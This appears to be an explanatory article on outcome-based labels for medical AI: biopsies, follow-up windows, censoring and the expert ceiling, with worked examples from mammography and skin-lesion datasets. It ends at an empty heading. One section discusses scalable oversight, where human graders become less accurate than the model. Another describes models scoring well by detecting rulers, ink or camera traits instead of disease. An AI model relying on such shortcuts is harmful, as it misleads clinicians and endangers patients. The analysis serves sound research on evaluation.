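# Biopsies, follow-up and patient outcomes as training and evaluation signals for medical AI

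## Why agreement with experts limits a medical model

Developers build most medical AI by supervised learning. They collect many cases, such as chest X-rays or photographs of moles, attach an answer, called a label, to each one, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. They also hold back some labelled cases to score the finished model, so the labels determine both what the model learns and how good it appears to be. Very often the label is an expert label, which records the judgement of one clinician or the consensus of several. An outcome-based label instead comes from a biopsy or another confirmatory test, a later diagnosis, or what eventually happened to the patient. It can be right where the experts were wrong, so a model trained on outcome-based labels can learn to outperform experts, and a study that scores the model against such labels can show that it does.

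### Where labels come from

Any test of a model needs a reference standard to determine whether the model was right. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method free of error. Results are usually given as sensitivity, the percentage of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the percentage of healthy cases that it clears. Both depend on the patients and the reference standard as well as the model. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, disease status is rarely certain, so a study can only establish how well the test and the reference standard agree.

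The possible sources of labels can be roughly ranked by how little they depend on somebody's reading of the same case that the model sees. One reader's opinion ranks lowest, and sometimes software has extracted that opinion from an old written report. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two large public chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with the collections' labels less than 60% of the time.

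Panels of radiologists read images more consistently than single radiologists do. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) collected six readings of each of 1,100 chest X-rays from two separate panels of three radiologists. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. For an enlarged heart, agreement was 0.51 between single readers and 0.66 between the panels' majority votes. For lung nodules, it rose from 0.18 to only 0.37. Majority voting can also discard information. When one reader had spotted a fracture, the colleagues who had missed it almost always accepted it after discussion, so a majority vote before the discussion would have missed some of those fractures. Two panels that agree may also both be wrong, and Duggan and colleagues measured consistency because they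 had no independent truth to compare the readings with.

A confirmatory test ranks above the panel because it is more definitive than the first assessment, as when a biopsy follows a suspicious mammogram. It adds information that the first image did not contain, although a pathologist still has to read the biopsy and pathologists disagree too. A later diagnosis can settle cases in which nobody ordered a confirmatory test at the time. A clinical outcome, such as a recurrence or a death, ranks highest because it is closest to what patients care about. It is also the furthest from the image, and much can happen in between, so a high rank does not guarantee accuracy.

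Medical fields differ greatly in the strength of the reference standards they use. The *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found in 2021 that 93 of 186 AI studies of cancer imaging used a definitive clinical standard, mostly tissue. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) audited 44 dental AI studies of a common inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the label was an expert's reading of the same image the model received, and only eight used a reference independent of that image.

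### The expert ceiling in training

The expert ceiling is the limit on what a model can learn, or on what a study can show it to achieve, when expert judgment defines the right answer. In training it follows from what the model is fitted to. Write x for the image, D = 1 if the patient has the disease, and H = 1 if the expert says "disease". Under the usual training methods, a model with enough data approaches P(H = 1 | x), the probability that an expert who looks at this image says "disease". The patient needs P(D = 1 | x), the probability of disease. The two are related as follows, where s(x) is the experts' sensitivity on images like x and c(x) is their specificity:

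P(H = 1 | x) = s(x) · P(D = 1 | x) + (1 − c(x)) · (1 − P(D = 1 | x))

Suppose first that expert errors are random, so that s and c are 90% on every image. The model then learns 0.1 + 0.8 · P(D = 1 | x). This differs from the true probability but increases with it, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every image the same way for both. When an image shows an unmistakable cancer, experts label it as cancer nine times in ten, so the model learns to output 0.9 and the cut-off classifies the image correctly. Any single expert would miss one such cancer in ten. A model can therefore be more accurate than each of the experts who labelled its training data, because it averages over their errors. Committees have the same advantage. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, that a majority consensus usually has a lower average error than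 the average individual clinician.

Errors that experts share do not average out. If one kind of tumour looks harmless to every expert, s(x) is close to zero for those images, and the model learns a probability close to zero. Adding more images and labellers does not correct this error, because it only brings the model's estimate closer to s(x).

Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work on human cadavers in which readers of a single digital dental X-ray view found 27% of the lesions confirmed under the microscope, compared with 89% for readers of a three-dimensional CT scan. Small lesions and lesions deep in spongy bone are the most likely to be missed. The X-ray file still contains some of the missing information. In one study, texture measurements from X-rays separated regions where only the CT showed a lesion from regions that were healthy on both. A model trained on experts' readings of the X-rays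 learns to ignore that texture, which a model trained on CT labels could learn to use.

A model trained on expert labels may still flag a lesion that the experts overlooked, if the lesion shares enough features with ones they caught. But those labels can't be used to tell whether this has happened.

### The expert ceiling in evaluation

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 cases, of which 100 are cancers. All the experts miss the same 20 cancers and, for simplicity, raise no false alarms, so their labels mark 80 cases as cancer and 920 as healthy. One model imitates the experts perfectly, and another detects cancer perfectly.

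| | Perfect imitator | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Agreement with expert labels | 100% | 98% |
| Sensitivity against expert labels | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity against expert labels | 100% | 97.8% |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 20 |

The 20 findings counted as the perfect detector's false alarms are real cancers that the experts missed. A model that found the experts' 80 cancers and flagged 20 healthy people at random would get the same scores as the perfect detector. A developer choosing among the three models by these scores would pick the one that imitates the experts, and a larger test set of the same kind would not change the choice.

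Alkhattab and Bokhary put the distinction in symbols. With M = 1 for a model that says "disease", a study with expert labels reports P(M = 1 | H = 1), while its title usually promises P(M = 1 | D = 1). They work out what the reported figure would mean for a model whose output depended on the disease only through the reader's label:

true sensitivity = Se(AI) · Se(H) + (1 − Sp(AI)) · (1 − Se(H))

Se(AI) and Sp(AI) are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the reader, and Se(H) is the reader's sensitivity against the disease. With a reported sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.98 and a reader who finds 27% of lesions, the result is about 0.26. This hypothetical result can't be used to correct a real model's figures, because the model may share more or fewer of the reader's misses than assumed here. The review includes two suggestive results for a commercial dental AI platform.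 Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% in another study against CT scans that two specialists had read blind. Clinicians in the CT study reached 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reference standard.

Disagreement among experts is a separate problem, because it lowers the score that even an expert can expect. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each expert answer as the toss of a biased coin, so that another expert matches the majority answer with probability p, the fraction of experts who gave it. At p = 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. At p = 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000, and the expert's likely score is not far above what guessing would achieve. The pattern held on 500 CheXpert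 X-rays that five radiologists labelled and three others were tested on. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time where the five were close to unanimous, and 63% of the time where the five had split three to two.

Disagreement among experts can make a weak model look strong. On the task of spotting support devices in X-rays, the radiologists' F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct) fell from 0.98 on clear images to 0.72 on disputed ones. Four general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini, scored about 0.76 on the disputed images, higher than the radiologists. On the clear images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by more than 0.20. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and trusting the comparison most where agreement is high. This is good advice for exposing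 a poor model, but it is less useful for a model that might surpass experts, because the cases on which experts already agree leave it the least room to outperform them.

### Grading a model that matches its graders

AI safety researchers study a general version of this difficulty called scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people can no longer reliably judge the answers. Many systems depend on human feedback, in which people grade a model's outputs and further training makes the model favor outputs with better grades. Medicine is reaching the point where this grading becomes hard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes classification models as performing near or above specialist level on narrow benchmarks in radiology, pathology and dermatology.

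A clinician's corrections become less useful as the model improves. Suppose a clinician grades yes-or-no diagnoses and is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the model. If the model is wrong on 30% of cases, it is wrong in about four out of five disagreements, and the corrections mostly help. Once the model's error rate also reaches 10%, the clinician is wrong in half of the disagreements. At a model error rate of 2%, the clinician is wrong in about 84% of them, and training on the corrections will make the model worse. A panel of graders delays this problem because random errors cancel out, but the errors the graders share remain. Kaul and Khurshid argue that using human opinion as ground truth makes it hard to achieve, or even recognise, performance beyond any expert's. Their examples include HealthBench, a chatbot benchmark in which another model grades the answers against criteria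 that clinicians wrote. A biopsy result, by contrast, does not become less reliable as the model improves.

Expert time is also scarce, and one response is to have cheaper annotators label images with an AI assistant. This risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgment. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) studied 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training, who judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Each student did the task twice, once alone and once with a classifier, in random order and at least four weeks apart. In the assisted session, the students gave their own answer, saw the classifier's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. The classifier had learned from the labels of a public image repository. The researchers deliberately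 fixed its accuracy on the 50 images at 70%, as measured by those same labels.

Assistance from the classifier raised the students' accuracy against the repository labels from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002). The researchers then had a new panel of one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents grade the 50 images, and the panel called 23 of them indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the primary analysis (p = 0.178). By the repository labels, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong after seeing the classifier's output. The counts were 116 and 26 on the indeterminate images, and 68 and 33 on the other 27. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from images the panel called indeterminate, where the classifier moved students towards the labelling convention it had learned.

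These results don't prove that the classifier made the students worse, or that the panel was right. The panel's three readers agreed only slightly with one another before discussion (a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale, where 1 is perfect agreement), and much of the drop in benefit came from leaving out the hard images, not from relabelling them. Baltay and colleagues still found no significant gain when they kept all 50 images, whether they counted the indeterminate ones as healthy or as diseased. They showed only that the measured benefit of assistance depended on whose labels were used to score the students. The students changed nearly one answer in ten after seeing the model's output, so labels made with such help partly reflect that output, and a test set labelled the same way would give the next model a higher score for agreeing with the first.

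Outcome-based labels avoid that circularity, but they may not be available until years after the image is taken. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025) gives the need for extensive follow-up as one reason expert opinion is so often used instead. Outcomes are also confounded by treatment and access to care, and the treating clinician never sees how the same patient would have fared under another decision. Many patients never get an outcome-based label. A dataset that requires tissue is limited to people who had a biopsy or an operation, as *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020) notes.

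## Turning tests and follow-up records into labels

A hospital's files contain the image, a radiologist's report, perhaps a pathology report from a few weeks later, and a record of visits that stops at some point. They rarely include a ready-made label for whether the image showed cancer. Researchers have to make several decisions to turn these records into an outcome-based label, and two teams that decide differently can give the same image opposite labels.

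### From an examination to a label

Labeling starts from an index examination, the image or visit that the model will be given. The model may receive only information from that date or earlier, because later records can reveal the label. A patient with several examinations can supply several index examinations, each with its own label, as long as they are all in the same set, either training or test.

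The developers then link each index examination to later records. Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, did this for 288,767 ultrasound examinations at NYU Langone Health in New York. Their software looked for pathology reports dated between 30 days before and 120 days after each examination, and extracted the diagnosis from the text. About 10% of the examinations had a pathology report in that period. The search included the days before the examination because some women have an ultrasound only after another type of scan has started the investigation. A hospital's own files miss diagnoses made elsewhere, so a woman who has her biopsy at another hospital looks healthy in them. Cancer registries, which collect diagnoses across a region, can supply many of the missing diagnoses.

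Someone must also decide which results count as positive. Shen and colleagues counted ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not yet spread out of the milk duct, as malignant, and atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in the duct, as benign. Where doctors seldom take tissue, the positive label may have to be based on change over time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification of Choroidal Melanoma* (Hurley, Coman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six AI studies of a cancer at the back of the eye that pathologists rarely confirm. One study defined the change from a harmless mole to a melanoma as growth of more than 0.5 mm within 24 months. That study and one other also relied on the consensus of two eye-cancer specialists, and none of the six reported how well its graders agreed.

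Negative labels are harder to assign, because the evidence is either a benign biopsy or no diagnosis by the end of a follow-up window. A benign biopsy can be wrong if the needle missed the tumour, and Montagnon and colleagues note that even a surgical sample may not represent the whole lesion. Shen and colleagues therefore checked whether the radiologist had considered each benign result consistent with the image. If not, the patient stayed in the test set only if they had surgery or a second, consistent biopsy within six months.

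Women without a biopsy had to meet other conditions to enter the test set. If the scan was normal or clearly benign, the woman had to have no malignant pathology in the next 15 months and another normal or benign examination 6 to 24 months later. Scans that the radiologist had called "probably benign" needed a longer or cleaner record. Shen and colleagues did not apply these rules to the training data, which included examinations with neither pathology nor follow-up. This is reasonable because the model gets many more images to learn from and can average over some random label errors, whereas label errors in the test set directly affect the measured score.

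The label must also match the part of the body shown in the image. A cancer in the left breast is of little use for labelling an image of the right one, so Shen and colleagues labelled each breast separately, and a breast with two lesions could have both a benign and a malignant label. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (Thrun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a mammography model that predicts risk for each breast separately.

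Even when a label is matched to the correct breast, the ultrasound images may not show the cancer, because each covers only a small area. Shen and colleagues therefore removed examinations from the test set if the breast had cancer but the radiologist had scored the scan as normal or benign. They also removed patients whose cancer had never been sampled under ultrasound guidance, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand. Most of the removed scans probably did not show the tumour, but these exclusions would also have removed scans on which the radiologist had overlooked a visible cancer. Those scans could have shown whether a model detects cancers that the radiologist missed. Expert judgment can therefore limit a test through the choice of cases, even when every label comes from pathology.

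### Choosing the follow-up window

Suppose a woman has a clear screening mammogram and is diagnosed with breast cancer 28 months later. The mammogram is labeled negative if the study uses a follow-up window of 12 or 24 months, but positive if the window is 36 months. A model that flags it would be scored as raising a false alarm under the shorter windows and as finding the cancer early under the longest one.

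Short follow-up windows are suited to testing whether the image already contained a detectable cancer. But they mislabel as negative the slow-growing cancers that everybody overlooked, which penalises a model that spotted them. Longer windows capture those cancers but add tumours that did not yet exist when the woman had her mammogram. The task then shifts from detecting cancer to predicting risk, and a low score may only mean that the image contained no clue.

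The screening schedule complicates the choice. In a programme that invites women every two years, this woman's next appointment would fall around January 2022. If many cancers are found at the next screen, a 24-month window will include or exclude them depending on whether the appointment took place in month 23 or month 25. Suppose she attended in January 2022 and the radiologists again saw nothing. Her cancer, diagnosed four months later, would be an interval cancer, one that appears after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The 2022 image would be positive under all three windows, but the label of the 2020 image would still depend on the window.

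Developers have a practical reason to prefer long windows because they yield more positives. In one of the two datasets used in *Longitudinal Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2026), the training portion had 1,108 breast examinations followed by cancer within five years, but only 352 followed by cancer within one year. A model's measured accuracy also changes with the window, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it. *RADIFUSION* (2023), a paper on another mammography risk model, gives separate results for cancers within one year, within two years and beyond two years.

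### Training on several windows at once

A developer can use several windows at once by making the label a list of yes-or-no answers, one per window. The answer y(t) is 1 if the woman receives a cancer diagnosis within t years of the image and 0 otherwise. For the woman above, the answers for years one to five are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The model outputs five matching probabilities, P(1) to P(5), each giving the cumulative risk of a diagnosis by the end of that year.

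Anyone with a diagnosis within two years also has one within three, so P(t) must never fall as t increases. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds this in by starting from a baseline risk B and adding an increment H for each year that cannot be negative:

P(k) = B + H₀ + H₁ + … + Hₖ₋₁

Training then minimises a binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to what actually happened. The total for one patient is a sum over the years:

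L = − Σₜ δ(t) · [ y(t) · log P(t) + (1 − y(t)) · log(1 − P(t)) ], for t = 1 to 5

The mask δ(t) equals 1 for years in which the patient's status is known and 0 for the others. It is needed because some patients' records end before the outcome is known, which is called censoring. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) sets the mask to 1 if follow-up lasted at least t years or if the patient has already had a diagnosis.

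Suppose the model gives the woman in the example risks of 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Her loss is about 9.1 (with natural logarithms), nearly all of it from the last three years, and training will raise the predicted risk for images like hers. Now suppose she moves to another city in February 2022 and is diagnosed there, so the dataset doesn't record her diagnosis. The mask keeps the first two years and drops the rest, which leaves a loss of 0.03. The model learns only, and correctly, that she had no diagnosis for two years. If the developers count her as healthy for all five years, the loss is 0.18, and training pushes the predicted risk towards zero for an image that preceded a cancer.

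Papers differ in how much weight they give to patients with longer follow-up. *Towards Early Detection* (2025) adds up the losses for the observed years, so a woman with five years of follow-up contributes more terms than a woman with one. *DBT-DINO* (2025) divides each patient's loss by the number of observed years, so all patients have equal weight. Both papers trained their models on digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

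### What censoring does to the estimated risk

A larger example shows the size of the errors. In a group of 1,000 women, ten develop cancer in each of the next five years, so the true five-year risk is 5%. Half of the women are due to move away at the end of the second year. Ten of those 500 have been diagnosed by then, and the other 490 leave with their outcome unknown. Fifteen of the 490 later develop cancer, but the dataset doesn't include their diagnoses, so it contains 35 cancers instead of 50.

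| Treatment of the 490 women who left | Cancers | Women counted | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records (the truth) | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Counted as healthy | 35 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Left out | 35 | 510 | 6.9% |
| Left out, with the others reweighted | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Counting the women who left follow-up as healthy leaves out almost a third of the cancers. The labels can do more harm in a real dataset if leaving is correlated with something visible in the image. For example, if one clinic loses contact with many of its patients, a model may learn to associate the look of that clinic's scans with low risk.

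Leaving the women out produces the opposite error, because the ten who had a diagnosis before they were due to move stay in the data, while the 490 who were still healthy at that point drop out. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights for the evaluation of survival prediction* explains that, generally, the later an event occurs, the more likely the patient is to leave first, so early events are over-represented among the patients who remain.

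The masked loss has the same weakness, because for year five it uses the same 510 women. A model that fitted them perfectly would predict an average risk of 6.9%. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment* presents the mask as a safeguard against bias from incomplete follow-up. That claim is too strong, because the mask prevents only the false negatives that come from counting censored patients as healthy.

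A standard remedy is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes. The analyst first estimates the probability that a patient is still under observation at each point in time. Each patient with a known outcome then receives a weight of one divided by that probability, taken at diagnosis or at the cut-off, whichever comes first. Patients censored before the cut-off receive a weight of zero. Finally, the analyst trains an ordinary classifier with these weights. In the example, all the women are under observation for the first two years and half are after that. The 20 early cancers therefore count once, and the other 490 women with known outcomes, 15 of whom have cancer, count twice. This gives the correct totals of 20 + 30 = 50 cancers among 20 + 980 = 1,000 women.

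The correction works here because the women who left had the same risk as those who stayed, but in practice the risks often differ. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes patients who respond poorly to a drug and transfer to another hospital, where they are also more likely to stop taking it. In cancer screening, the equivalent would be a woman who finds a lump and goes straight to a specialist centre elsewhere. The weights can account for recorded characteristics that predict who leaves, but not for unrecorded reasons.

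### Positives from biopsy, negatives from follow-up

Doctors can't biopsy thousands of healthy people to confirm that they are healthy. Most datasets with outcome-based labels therefore use a mixed reference standard, in which tissue samples confirm the positives and follow-up supports many of the negatives. Label quality varies with how strongly doctors initially suspected disease.

In a study by Shen and colleagues, ten board-certified breast radiologists and an AI system read ultrasound images of 1,024 breasts. Pathology had confirmed cancer in 73, and another 535 had only benign biopsy or surgery results. The remaining 416 had never had a biopsy, but radiologists had judged them likely benign and a follow-up one to two years later was also benign.

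The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen breast without it. The AI system reached 0.962 and the radiologists averaged 0.924. On the biopsied breasts alone, the figures fell to 0.941 and 0.896. Benign lesions that led to a biopsy tend to resemble cancer, whereas most of the 416 unbiopsied breasts were easy to recognize as cancer-free.

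Over all 1,024 breasts, the radiologists cleared 80.7% of those without cancer, and the AI system cleared 85.6% when set to the same sensitivity. Among the biopsied breasts without cancer, the radiologists cleared 69.8% and the AI system about 78%. These figures imply that both cleared roughly 95% of the unbiopsied breasts, so almost all of the AI system's advantage came from benign lesions that had been biopsied. This is reassuring in one respect, because the advantage depends mostly on the best-confirmed labels and little on radiologists' own follow-up readings.

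It also makes the comparison harder on the radiologists. The 535 benign breasts were in that group because a clinician had found something suspicious enough to biopsy. They are, in effect, earlier false alarms, and ten other radiologists with similar training are likely to repeat many of them. The AI system had no comparable disadvantage. Such breasts made up about half of the reader study but only about a tenth of the full test set. If the same clearance rates held in the full test set, the AI system's lead in specificity would shrink from about five percentage points to roughly one. Statistical corrections exist for patients who never had the confirmatory test, but they require assumptions about how doctors chose whom to biopsy.

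### Separating correctness from agreement

Expert opinions are still worth collecting when pathology is available, as long as they are not part of the reference standard. De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, used this design to test ChatGPT-4o, by then an old general-purpose model, on 90 growths on the surface of the eye that pathologists had examined under the microscope. Forty were cancers or precancers and 50 were benign. Three specialists separately reached a consensus from the clinical records and images, and the researchers linked the pathology results to the cases only afterwards.

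Given both images and text, the model classified 71 of the 90 lesions correctly, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 76.0%. Every lesion had a tissue result, so the benign cases were as well confirmed as the malignant ones. But requiring a tissue result also meant that the sample had a far larger share of cancers than an ordinary eye clinic would see. The model's input also depended on expert judgment, because the same three specialists wrote the text descriptions.

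De Luca and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for the model's agreement with the specialists, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's results against pathology give the same value. It was right on 78.9% of lesions where chance would give 50%, and (0.789 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is 0.58. The match may be a coincidence, or the paper may have mislabeled the agreement with pathology as agreement with the specialists. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the specialists' consensus was against pathology, so readers can't tell whether the model did better or worse than they did. The study's design allowed that comparison, and future studies could include it by reporting three results: model against pathology, experts against pathology, and model against experts.

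### What a study has to report

The rules for describing a reference standard changed little when they were extended to AI. STARD-AI, the AI version of the STARD 2015 guideline, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing detectors of AI-written text, paraphrases STARD-AI's 40 items. According to that paraphrase, researchers must describe their reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, explain why they chose it, and give its cut-offs or categories, separating those fixed in advance from exploratory ones.

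Other STARD-AI items, carried over from STARD 2015, cover points where follow-up labels tend to go wrong. Researchers have to report whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the model's output, how the analysis handled missing and indeterminate results, how much time passed between the model's test and the reference standard, and what treatment the patient had in between. One of the items added for AI covers who labelled the data, with what expertise and by what procedure. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* similarly describes STARD-AI as keeping the older principles and adding items on the origin and annotation of datasets.

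A study that followed these items would let a reader work out that the image from the woman screened in January 2020 counted as negative, and why. The items require disclosure but set no minimum standard. A study can satisfy them with a six-month follow-up window, or with a panel's reading of the same image that the model received, as long as it describes the choice and gives a reason.

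## Biopsy results as labels for skin lesions

Skin lesions suit outcome-based labels unusually well. A doctor who suspects melanoma removes some or all of the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. If someone photographed the lesion first, the photograph and the pathologist's diagnosis soon form a labelled case, and developers don't have to choose how long to follow the patient. But doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them and rarely biopsy rashes, so developers have to decide how to label everything else.

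### Mixed training labels and biopsy-proven tests

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network without requiring a biopsy for every image, but used biopsied lesions for the main test. The 127,463 training and validation images came from Stanford's clinics and 18 online collections. Dermatologists had labelled the online images, but biopsies had not necessarily confirmed their diagnoses. On validation images from this pool, the network separated benign growths, malignant growths and other conditions with 72.1% accuracy, while two dermatologists scored about 66%. Esteva and colleagues called that comparison inconclusive because other dermatologists had supplied the labels used for scoring.

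The main test drew on 1,942 images with biopsy results. At least 21 dermatologists viewed samples of 111 to 135 images and chose between treating or biopsying the lesion and reassuring the patient. One task was to tell common skin cancers from harmless warty growths. The other two were to tell melanomas from moles, first in ordinary photographs and then in dermoscopy images, which doctors take through an illuminated magnifier. The network's AUROC was above 0.91 on every task. Most dermatologists fell below its curve, meaning that the network found more of the cancers when set to the same specificity as the dermatologist. The samples were small, with only 33 melanomas among the ordinary photographs, and the dermatologists worked without a medical history or an examination. But unlike the validation score, this comparison did not depend on other dermatologists' opinions.

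Two years later, Google researchers built a model covering 26 common skin conditions, including acne, eczema and psoriasis (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019, *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*). Biopsies were impractical for most of these conditions, so a panel of three dermatologists supplied the reference diagnosis for each test case instead. On a sample of 963 cases, the model's first diagnosis matched the panel's 67% of the time, compared with 63% for six other dermatologists and 45% for primary care doctors.

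The labels could explain the model's four-point lead over dermatologists, but probably not its larger lead over primary care doctors. Dermatologists disagree about rashes, so some of their apparent errors may have been reasonable diagnoses that the panel did not share. The model also had an advantage in predicting the panel's diagnoses, because it had learned from the combined votes of up to 29 dermatologists per case, and the researchers combined the test panel's votes by the same rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of pathology as a limitation. It applies to the cancers too, since they counted a growth as malignant if the panel thought it was.

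### How public collections label benign lesions

Many later models learned from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images, and from HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopy images that forms part of it. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, assembled the images from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Pathology supports 53.3% of HAM10000's labels, compared with 26.3% for the ISIC Archive in February 2018, before it included HAM10000.

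The remaining HAM10000 labels have three sources. A mole could count as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly single-cell resolution, provided the diagnosis for some benign growths on the face. For other typical benign lesions, two of the dataset's creators independently reviewed the image, and the lesion entered the set only if both gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. All three methods were used only to label lesions as benign, so every cancer in the collection has a tissue diagnosis. A melanoma that both reviewers mistook for a benign lesion could still have entered the collection with a benign label.

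Expert opinion also influenced the pathology labels somewhat. Tschandl and colleagues compared each pathology diagnosis with the image, and if the two seemed incompatible they checked for a mix-up, reviewed the report and sometimes re-examined the slide. This is a sensible way to catch swapped samples, but it subjected surprising diagnoses to more scrutiny than expected ones, and surprising diagnoses are the ones that could teach a model something dermatologists don't know. The team also excluded lesions with ambiguous reports, such as those favouring a mole without ruling out an early melanoma, so HAM10000 can't be used to test a model on the lesions that pathologists found hardest to classify.

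### Photographs that reveal the doctor's suspicion

When all cancers have had a biopsy and many benign lesions have not, any sign of a planned biopsy in a photograph helps predict the label. Doctors often place a small ruler next to a worrying lesion or mark it with surgical ink before they cut. If rulers and ink are common in pictures of cancers and rare in pictures of harmless moles, training rewards a model for detecting them. The model will still score well on held-out images from the same clinics, where the marks are just as predictive. But it may mistake a harmless mole with ink around it for cancer, or miss a melanoma that no doctor has marked yet. The computer scientist Mark Yatskar told Scheffler of *Penn Today* that neural networks for medical images easily pick up such spurious correlations.

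The published counts for HAM10000 show roughly how well a program could score by detecting biopsies instead of melanoma. About 5,340 of the images show biopsied lesions, including all 1,113 melanoma images. A program that detected only whether a lesion had been biopsied, and flagged every biopsied lesion as melanoma, would have a sensitivity of 100%. It would correctly clear about 4,680 of the 8,902 other images, a specificity of 53%. Its AUROC would be 0.76, even though it could not distinguish melanoma from any other biopsied lesion.

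The camera could provide a similar clue. Most of the unbiopsied images came from a follow-up programme in Vienna that used a single imaging system. Only 24 of that programme's 3,954 images show melanomas (0.6%), compared with 342 of the 2,259 images from Queensland (15%). A model that recognised the Vienna system's colours or sharpness could guess "benign" and usually be right. Tschandl and colleagues cropped these images to a standard size and corrected strong colour casts in the collection, which should remove part of the difference. The counts don't establish whether any particular model has used this shortcut.

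Developers can crop out rulers and ink, or make sure that benign training images contain them as often as malignant ones do. They can also test a model only on biopsied lesions, which doctors had similar reasons to photograph. Testing this way removes most of the clue, but it leaves out the lesions that nobody thought worth a biopsy.

### The same network with two sets of labels

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) directly compared expert and biopsy labels. It used 804 images of biopsied lesions from HAM10000 and the ISIC Archive, half melanomas and half moles. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals classified the images through online questionnaires, with about 20 dermatologists per image. This gave each image two labels, the biopsy result and the dermatologists' majority vote, which agreed on only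 527 of the 804 images.

The researchers trained one standard network design, ResNet-50, on each set of labels and scored both versions against each set. They used 384 HAM10000 images for testing, because HAM10000 records which images show the same lesion and they could keep such images from appearing in both training and test data. They divided the 384 into four parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the other images, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The average accuracies were:

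| Labels used in training | Scored against majority vote | Scored against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A developer who had only the dermatologists' labels would have preferred the network trained on them by more than ten points, but the network trained on biopsies was nearly ten points better when judged by the biopsy results. The dermatologists' majority vote was right on 65.1% of the test images, about the same as the network trained on it and clearly worse than the network trained on biopsies.

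The dermatologists' vote matched the biopsy on 65.1% of the test images, so a perfect melanoma detector would have agreed with the vote equally often. If their mistakes had been unrelated to how the lesion looked, no model could have agreed with the vote more often than that. The network trained on their votes agreed with it on 75.0% of the images, so it must have learned to predict some of their mistakes from the image. Even a vote among 20 people does not remove such errors, because the voters share them.

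Hekler and colleagues tested only one network design, on a small dataset. All the lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so both dermatologists and networks would probably score higher on routine cases, and the gap between the two kinds of label would probably narrow. Junior doctors completed 92 of the 144 questionnaires, so a panel of senior dermatologists might have produced better labels. But signs of a planned biopsy are unlikely to explain the second network's advantage, because the moles had been biopsied as well.

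### Skin tones that the training images leave out

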